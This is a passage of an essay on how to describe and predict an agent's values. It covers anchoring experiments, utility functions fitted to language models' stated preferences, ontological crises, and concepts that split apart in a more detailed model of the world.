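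Later studies suggest that the original figures for products were unusually large. The original study had only 55 students, so each fifth contained about 11. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the procedure and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, note that anchors reliably influence factual estimates, while the results for preferences are inconsistent. A meta-analysis of 53 studies, co-written by Maniadis, found a moderate effect on prices, smaller than the early studies had reported, and no clear effect of financial incentives. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a broader meta-analysis, found evidence that incentives and randomly chosen anchors reduce or remove the anchoring effect.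 Arbitrary numbers probably do affect some prices, but rarely by a factor of three.

### Constructed values or a biased planner

Ariely and colleagues think that people often have no price in mind until someone asks. People have a range of acceptable prices, something arbitrary determines which one they give first, and their later answers stay consistent with it. As evidence, the researchers played people three different noises and asked about payments of 10, 50 and then 90 cents, or the same amounts in reverse. For the third noise, people who had started at 10 cents wanted about 45 cents and people who had started at 90 wanted about 63, although the most recent number would have pushed them the other way. If people had simply treated the numbers as information, the order shouldn't have mattered.

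In a later paper, *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, the same researchers argue that after trying a sample of an experience, some people don't even know whether it is good or bad. In one study, they asked some students whether they would pay to hear a poetry reading and others whether they would attend if someone paid them. The first group then tended to offer money to attend, while the second tended to demand payment. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, say most researchers hold a middle position, that people construct preferences when a situation is new to them.

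The other reading is that people have definite values and a biased planner. On this view, a person dislikes the noise to a fixed degree, and the irrelevant number distorts how she converts that dislike into a price. A third experiment fits this reading well. People with high social security numbers demanded $5.76 on average to hear the noise again, and people with low ones demanded $3.55. But when they ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, their social security numbers made no detectable difference.

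Money is not the whole explanation, however, because a similar effect appeared when people chose between hearing the noise and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. On average, those first asked about one minute of noise preferred up to 82 seconds of it to the drink, while those first asked about three minutes preferred up to 162 seconds. A defender of the biased planner could answer that people are bad at trading off any two quantities, and behaviour alone can't refute this, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

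A combination of the two readings seems most plausible. People may have fairly definite values about which of two familiar things is better, but much less definite values about how much of one is worth a given amount of the other. If so, the friend should trust his prediction that the woman will choose tea over coffee more than any estimate of what she would pay for the tea.

Ariely and colleagues also warn against treating consistency as proof of values. If someone made her first choice arbitrarily, remembered it, and kept her later choices consistent with it, she would look exactly like someone who had known what she wanted all along. This matters for language models because the main evidence that they have values is the consistency of their answers.

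### Utility functions for language models

A language model's developer is in much the same position as Dennett's Martians. The developer has all of the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns text into more text, and can run the model to find the probability of any answer. This completely describes the computation, though not the electrons in the chips. Even so, researchers describe language models by their preferences.

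Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this on 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama and Qwen. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They then repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, with the options in both orders, and fitted a utility function to the answers. In this function each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

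Φ[(μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should prefer *x* about 84% of the time.

The function uses 1,000 numbers to cover 124,750 possible pairs, so if it fitted well, it would be much shorter than a list of preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that it fitted larger models better. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. A model that chose at random between each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1%.

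A harder test is whether utilities fitted to these answers predict a different kind of behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, but the smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so only 36.6% of the time. Training that smaller model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly raised its agreement with the assembly on new pairs from 73.2% to 90.6%, but its open answers matched its new utilities only 30.0% of the time. The training evidently changed the model's stated preferences, but those preferences poorly predict its answers when the question lists no options.

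### How wording affects a model's preferences

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities depended on wording by translating the questions, rephrasing them, adding typing errors, relabelling the options and placing the questions inside long programming tasks. The utilities stayed strongly correlated across these changes for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the only models tested this way. This is good evidence that the models' broad rankings are stable. But the outcomes ranged from an asteroid devastating the Earth to receiving a kayak, and a correlation over that range can remain high even if many close comparisons change.

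Small changes can matter a great deal for the paper's most widely reported results, which are exchange rates between lives. Mazeika and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o would trade about 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan. They calculate such rates by fitting

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

to the utility of *N* lives in each country. Suppose *a* is 0.2 for both countries. A rate of 10 to 1 then requires the two values of *b* to differ by only 0.46, when utilities run from about −3 to 3. If a new wording changed this difference by 0.2, the rate would become about 4 to 1 or 27 to 1, with little effect on the overall correlation.

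Other evidence shows that the form of a question does matter. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model, when asked directly, may deny valuing one country's people above another's, even though its answers to many separate comparisons imply that it does. This resembles a preference reversal, since two ways of asking about the same values give conflicting answers. When two outcomes were close in value, GPT-4o often picked whichever was labelled A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. Sensitivity to wording is also common outside questions about preferences. Melanie Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that formatting alone, such as spacing and punctuation, could change Llama-2-13B's accuracy on a task by up to 76 percentage points.

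Mazeika and colleagues interpret a model's habit of always picking A, or always picking B, whichever order the outcomes are in, as its way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't offer that option. They average the answers over the two orders, which turns "always A" into a 50% preference for each outcome, and the utility function then predicts new answers much better. Their interpretation may be right, but averaging would also improve the predictions if picking A were a bias unrelated to indifference. Choosing between these explanations again means deciding what belongs to the reward function and what belongs to the planner.

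The paper dates from February 2025 and tested only models from 2024 or earlier, so its specific exchange rates may not hold for newer ones. Researchers can repeat the method on any model that answers questions, and a fair repetition would also include a "no preference" option.

### Signs that a value description is failing

Every value-based description leads to some wrong predictions, so the friend needs to check whether his errors are random or whether something else he knows would help him predict them. Suppose he predicts tea on 100 mornings, 20 of them Mondays, and is wrong only ten times, always on a Monday. The odds against ten random errors all falling on Mondays are about 94 million to 1, so he has left out something about Mondays, perhaps an early meeting for which she wants stronger caffeine.

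Adding the meeting to his description of the woman is reasonable if it also predicts what she orders before early meetings on other days. Adding only "except on Mondays" is worthless if he then needs another exception for Thursdays. An error can also recur because the planner is wrong, as it was for the Zurich students, whose answers looked strange until the researchers allowed for distorted probabilities. In that case, giving the woman new wants would make her description longer but no more accurate.

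The other warning sign is that her values need redefining in every new setting. Suppose she visits many cafés with the same ten drinks, and the friend has to name a new favourite for each. Naming one of ten drinks takes about 3.3 bits, the same as recording what she always orders there, so his list of favourites is just a list of her orders. If one favourite covers all the cafés, he needs the 3.3 bits only once, and he can predict her order at the next café before she walks in.

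The best test of a value-based description is to fit it in one setting and use it to predict behaviour in another without refitting it. Isaiah Andrews, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues did this in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022), using data on how people value lotteries against sure payments. Flexible machine learning methods tended to predict better than economic models when trained and tested on the same kind of data, but the economic models were more reliable when trained on some experiments and tested on others.

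## Stating where the description stops holding

A description that predicts the woman's orders in many cafés may still fail when she has a high fever. Every approximation fails somewhere, so anyone who relies on one should state the conditions under which it holds and how much error to expect within them.

The ideal gas law, for example, gives the pressure of a gas as *p* = *nRT*/*V*, where *n* is the amount of gas, *T* its temperature, *V* its volume and *R* a constant that is the same for every gas. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 25°C in a 24-litre container, it predicts about 1.03 bar. The more detailed van der Waals equation, which uses two extra numbers for each kind of gas, gives almost the same answer. But if someone squeezes the gas into half a litre, the ideal gas law predicts about 50 bar and the van der Waals equation about 40. Which gas is in the container hardly matters until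 the density is high.

The friend can state a range for the woman's values in the same form. He could say that she will order tea if the café has it, on mornings when she is well and has read the menu. He could add that he expects to be wrong about one time in ten and trusts this for the next year. Within such a range, her wants, beliefs and options are close to closed, so knowing more about her brain would hardly improve his predictions. If she has a fever of 40°C, she is outside the range, and her body temperature may predict her behaviour better than her taste in drinks does.

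### The intentional stance as a low-energy approximation

When particles collide too weakly to break atoms apart, physicists can treat atoms as basic and ignore what is inside them. Charlie Steiner's *Philosophy as low-energy approximation* compares Dennett's intentional stance to this approximation. The atoms that make up a person behave roughly like an agent, but only because of regularities that the laws of physics don't guarantee. A reader of the post gave the extreme example of a human body in a vacuum, which stops acting like an agent with interesting goals.

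Steiner criticizes using extreme thought experiments to discover what people really value. The blogger Scott Alexander had compared these experiments to smashing protons together, which is unusual but reveals something fundamental. Steiner thinks they mostly produce "junk", because they push people's intuitions beyond the situations in which those intuitions work. A person may not have values that cover every physically possible situation, even if it is convenient to pretend otherwise.

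A critic replied that negative results are still information, and that thought experiments can make us aware of what our minds do unconsciously. Steiner already accepted part of this, agreeing that one extreme counterexample is enough to refute Kant if he claims that nobody should ever lie. They disagree about whether some other theory must survive every such test. I think Steiner is right that there may be no such theory, but a strange case can still show where a description begins to fail.

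Physicists can calculate where the ideal gas law fails because they have a better theory to compare it with. Nobody has such a theory of a whole person, so the friend has to find the limits of his description by testing it or by checking whether its assumptions still hold.

### Self-modification, merged minds and addiction

Armstrong argues that the empathy modules people use to judge one another's preferences work well only in typical situations. He would consider the characters in *Star Trek* more typical than the people of seventh-century China, because the characters are slight variations on modern humans, while the Chinese of that time had very different ideas about hierarchy and good behaviour. Even they are typical compared with the minds that could exist. A historian can presumably learn to understand seventh-century China, so practice can extend the range of situations in which the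 modules work, but nobody has had practice with minds that rewrite or merge themselves.

Suppose the woman could take a pill that would make her like water as much as she now likes tea. A glass of water is worth 0.1 by her present values and 1 by the values she would have afterwards. The optimality assumption doesn't specify which values her choice should serve. The friend could assume it serves her present values, which is reasonable for a single pill. But if she can revise her tastes every day, a forecast for next year depends mainly on which revisions she will make, and her present taste for tea may reveal little about that.

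Merging two minds creates a different problem, because even complete descriptions of both people's values would not be enough to predict what the merged agent wants. Suppose tea is worth 1 to the woman and coffee 0.6, while tea is worth 0.2 to a stranger and coffee 1. If surgeons joined their brains and the resulting agent added the two reward functions, it would prefer coffee by 1.6 to 1.2. But we could have tripled all the woman's numbers without changing what a perfect planner would order for her, and then the merged agent would prefer tea by 3.2 to 2.8. The scale of her numbers, which was arbitrary when we described her alone, now determines the prediction.

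Severe addiction is a real case. Suppose a man takes heroin on 28 days out of 30 and says every day that he wants to stop. His actions serve his values on 28 days if he wants heroin, but on only two if he wants to stop. The optimality assumption therefore counts against his claim that he wants to stop, just as it ruled out the idea that the woman who ate cake at parties wanted to be ill. His drug use alone doesn't support his claim, but other behaviour might, such as giving his sister his bank card so that he can't buy more heroin.

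The friend can still predict quite confidently that the man will take heroin tomorrow, but cannot infer what the man values from what he does. A description can therefore have a wider range for predicting behaviour than for deciding how to help someone, and the two ranges are worth stating separately.

### Carrying a value from an old model to a new one

In all these cases the agent changes or is unusual, but a value can also become unclear because people revise their picture of the world. An *ontology* is the set of things that a model treats as existing. If an agent adopts a new ontology that lacks something its goal refers to, the goal no longer has a clear meaning. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. The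 agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined.

De Blanc's solution is to build a map φ from the new model to the old one. If *U* gives the value of each state in the old model, the value of a new state *s* is *U*(φ(*s*)). If the map is uncertain, the new state gets the average value of the old states it might correspond to.

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations.

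To find φ, De Blanc also uses a second map, from the old model to the new one, and judges the two maps together by how well each model can imitate the other:

1. Take a location in the new model and translate it into the old model.
2. Use the old model to predict what happens when the agent moves left or right, and translate the result back.
3. Measure how far this differs from what the new model predicts, and do the same for what the agent would see.
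4. Repeat all this with the two models swapped, add up the differences, and adjust the maps to make the total as small as possible.

A computer search from random starting points found several candidate solutions. The table shows the best one after ten runs. The last column shows the map applied to a goal that De Blanc doesn't discuss, standing in the old location 3.

| New location | Corresponding old location | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old location 3 |
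|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right end, but the models match only approximately. If the agent moves right from the new location 3, it will certainly reach location 4. Predicting this through the old model gives location 4 a probability of only about 36%, because the old corridor has no middle location.

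The last column shows a limitation of the method. The old location 3 was both the third from the left and the second from the right, which are different places in the longer corridor. The map gives full value to the second from the right and half to the third from the left. It was built only from how the agent moves and what it sees, so it doesn't reflect why the agent wanted to be there. If the agent had cared about being two steps from the left-hand door, it would now go to the wrong place.

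De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, it requires the agent's senses and possible movements to stay the same, and the calculation becomes impractical for large models. The method would be unnecessary if the agent's goal were defined in terms of what it perceives, which doesn't change when its model does. De Blanc rejects this because people usually build an agent to change the world, and its perceptions are only a proxy for those changes.

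People seem to manage without any such map. Wei Dai's *Ontological crisis in humans* suggests that they keep their old ontology and values, and add a few rules for consulting the new physics when they need it. The woman can learn quantum mechanics and still order tea as she did before, so the friend can usually go on predicting her from her everyday concepts.

### Rescuing a value

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky proposes that if something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should by default value that other thing in the same way. Suppose a woman values diamonds and her friends. When she learns that a diamond is a lattice of carbon atoms, she should value the lattice, and she should value her friends no less after learning that they are bodies made of cells. Yudkowsky argues against concluding that nothing she values exists just because physics contains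 neither diamonds nor friends as basic things.

Yudkowsky's example is a species that values warmth for its own sake. Its scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles, and some members despair because there is "really" no heat, only moving particles. He thinks they have confused a fact with a judgement. It is a fact that heat isn't basic, but the claim that only basic things are worth caring about is a judgement, and they are free to reject it.

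Yudkowsky is also clear that the rescue is a judgement. He compares someone who has stopped caring about warmth with someone who now values the motion of particles. Both are consistent, and neither has a reason to become more like the other, so a confused person can't use consistency to decide which to become. He appeals instead to the intuition that it isn't sensible to end up valuing nothing.

Someone describing another person is trying to predict what she will do, not decide what she should do. Yudkowsky's default is a good prediction in easy cases, since people kept heating their homes after physicists explained heat. It is less reliable in the harder cases he describes. If a species had used one word for the warmth of a fireplace and the "heat" of a chili pepper, its members might come to value both after learning that the two are physically different, or they might change their minds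 about one of them.

A value may also rest on a false theory. Suppose the species had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and had decided that this fluid made warmth good. Once they learned that caloric didn't exist, it would be more natural for them to start again from their original liking for warmth than to look for whatever most resembles caloric, perhaps electricity. Yudkowsky suggests the same for someone who thinks that goodness is whatever God wants and then stops believing in God.

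It is less obvious how far back to go when the theory doesn't rest on a factual mistake. He imagines Alice, who believes in private property and then realises that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. She could keep her theory and stop worrying about individual atoms, or she could reconsider from scratch what her feelings about ownership imply. An observer who knew only that Alice respected property before this discovery couldn't be sure which she would do.

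### What a utility function is about

These problems are partly about what a utility function should take as its input. Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues against the view Demski calls *reductive utility*, in which the input is a complete physical state of the universe. On this view, if someone values beauty, her utility function must contain a procedure for finding beauty in an arrangement of particles. In the version Demski attacks, a computer must also be able to calculate the utility of any such state to any desired accuracy.

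Requiring an agent's utility function to be computable excludes some preferences that seem reasonable. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. We can write its history as a string with a 0 for each day it doesn't press the button and a 1 for each day it does. A computer reading the string can output 10 when it reaches a 1. But if the string is all zeros, the computer can never output −10, because a 1 might still come later.

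Demski prefers a theory due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which utilities belong to events, such as "she gets tea". An event need not specify a complete world, and complete worlds need not exist in the theory at all. If *A* and *B* can't both happen, their utilities must satisfy

*U*(*A* or *B*) = [P(*A*)*U*(*A*) + P(*B*)*U*(*B*)] / [P(*A*) + P(*B*)].

If tea is worth 1 and has a probability of 0.6, and coffee is worth 0.6 and has a probability of 0.2, then "tea or coffee" is worth (0.6 + 0.12)/0.8 = 0.9. This calculation doesn't require evaluating any arrangements of particles. Similarly, the agent with the button can estimate how likely it is ever to press the button, and lower the estimate each day that it doesn't.

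Vanessa Kosoy replied that we can avoid microphysics without giving up utility functions. A utility function can take as input a description of the world in the agent's own large-scale terms. An agent who cares about people has a model of what a person is, perhaps with a fuzzy boundary, and a utility function that depends on the things that fit the model. Microphysics becomes relevant only when the agent learns a more detailed account of how those things behave.

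Demski accepted that this was one way to keep utility from depending on the microscopic state, so he and Kosoy disagree about less than the title of his post suggests. He doubted that people have a single large-scale description in terms of which all their values are defined. The same person may think about a dinner party as an economist, in terms of what each guest would pay for, and then in terms of its "good energy", and combining the two may take philosophical work. Kosoy answered that this is a fact about people, whose preferences are only partly coherent and change over time. She would use observation to learn how they change and wouldn't expect a theory of ideal agents to predict it.

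A later reviewer of Demski's post agreed that the problem of ontology is real, but pointed out that his alternative doesn't specify the language in which an agent describes events, or how the agent should revise an event's value as it learns. The reviewer also gave an example in which the probability of ever pressing the button can't be computed either, so moving from worlds to events doesn't always help.

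In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth also locates values in the agent's own model. He argues that people value *latent variables*, things they infer rather than observe directly, such as trees or other people's happiness. These can't be complete physical states, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. He emphasises that locating values in the model is difficult because people care about how things are, not only how they seem. For example, people can hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is happy, even if they will never find out.

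Some latent variables correspond to something in the world. Wentworth thinks that even an alien would notice the pattern we call trees, because examining one tree gives information about others. But someone might also value the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe they are, even though there are no ghosts.

Wentworth asks how an AI system could help such a person, which requires knowing what in the world, if anything, her values refer to. Predicting her requires less. If she leaves out food for her grandmother's ghost every Friday, the friend can treat the ghost as part of her model and predict that she will do it again next Friday. For prediction, it is enough that values concern variables in the agent's own model. To say whether her values are satisfied, he also needs something in the world that those variables refer to.

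Kosoy and Wentworth therefore give the friend most of what he needs. He doesn't have to state the woman's preferences over arrangements of particles, and his description would not be undermined if she had none. Demski's doubts still matter when the woman's different ways of describing a situation favour different choices.

### Borderline cases and concepts that split

Saying that someone values diamonds can be meaningful even if nobody can say exactly what counts as a diamond. Every coarse concept has borderline cases. Temperature, for example, applies to a litre of helium but not to a single atom, and thermometer readings are meaningful even though there is no exact number of atoms at which temperature begins.

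Suppose a man buys diamonds for rings. He would buy the same stones whether we set the minimum size of a diamond at 50 carbon atoms, a thousand or a million, because a one-carat diamond contains about 10²² atoms. The imprecision in the word "diamond" is harmless here, since every reasonable way of removing it leads to the same predictions.

Laboratory-grown diamonds raise a more serious problem. Suppose that every diamond he has bought was mined. He might like the crystal itself, its formation deep in the Earth, or any mixture of the two. Let α be the weight he gives, per carat, to the crystal and 1 − α the weight he gives to its natural origin. A one-carat mined stone is worth α + (1 − α) = 1 for any α, so we can't infer α from his past purchases. If a jeweller now offers him a two-carat laboratory stone for the same price, it is worth 2α to him. He should take it if α is more than a half,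 and the mined stone if α is less.

Armstrong calls this *model splintering*. A value that was clear in an old model becomes unclear in a more detailed one, because features that always went together no longer do. He suggests that "honour" has split in a similar way into several more specific ideas. Almost any value would splinter if we allowed contrived extensions, such as "diamonds, except the next one he sees", so Armstrong counts only simple and natural ones, and both accounts of the man's taste in diamonds qualify.

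The friend might settle the matter by asking him. Armstrong distinguishes preferences someone has but hasn't expressed in enough detail from preferences that are not yet determined. If the man gives the same answer however the friend asks, the friend was probably just missing information. If his answer depends on whether the jeweller first mentions the stone's size or its origin, there may be nothing more to discover, as with the choices on which Dennett's two interpreters of Ella disagreed. The friend should then give both stones a substantial probability, and a relative buying one as a gift should not claim to know which he wants.

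Even then, the man values diamonds. Both accounts of his taste imply that he will choose a mined diamond over a glass copy at the same price, and that he will look for his ring if he loses it. But his value does not determine a choice between the two stones, so a careful description would list that choice as outside its range until he has made up his mind.
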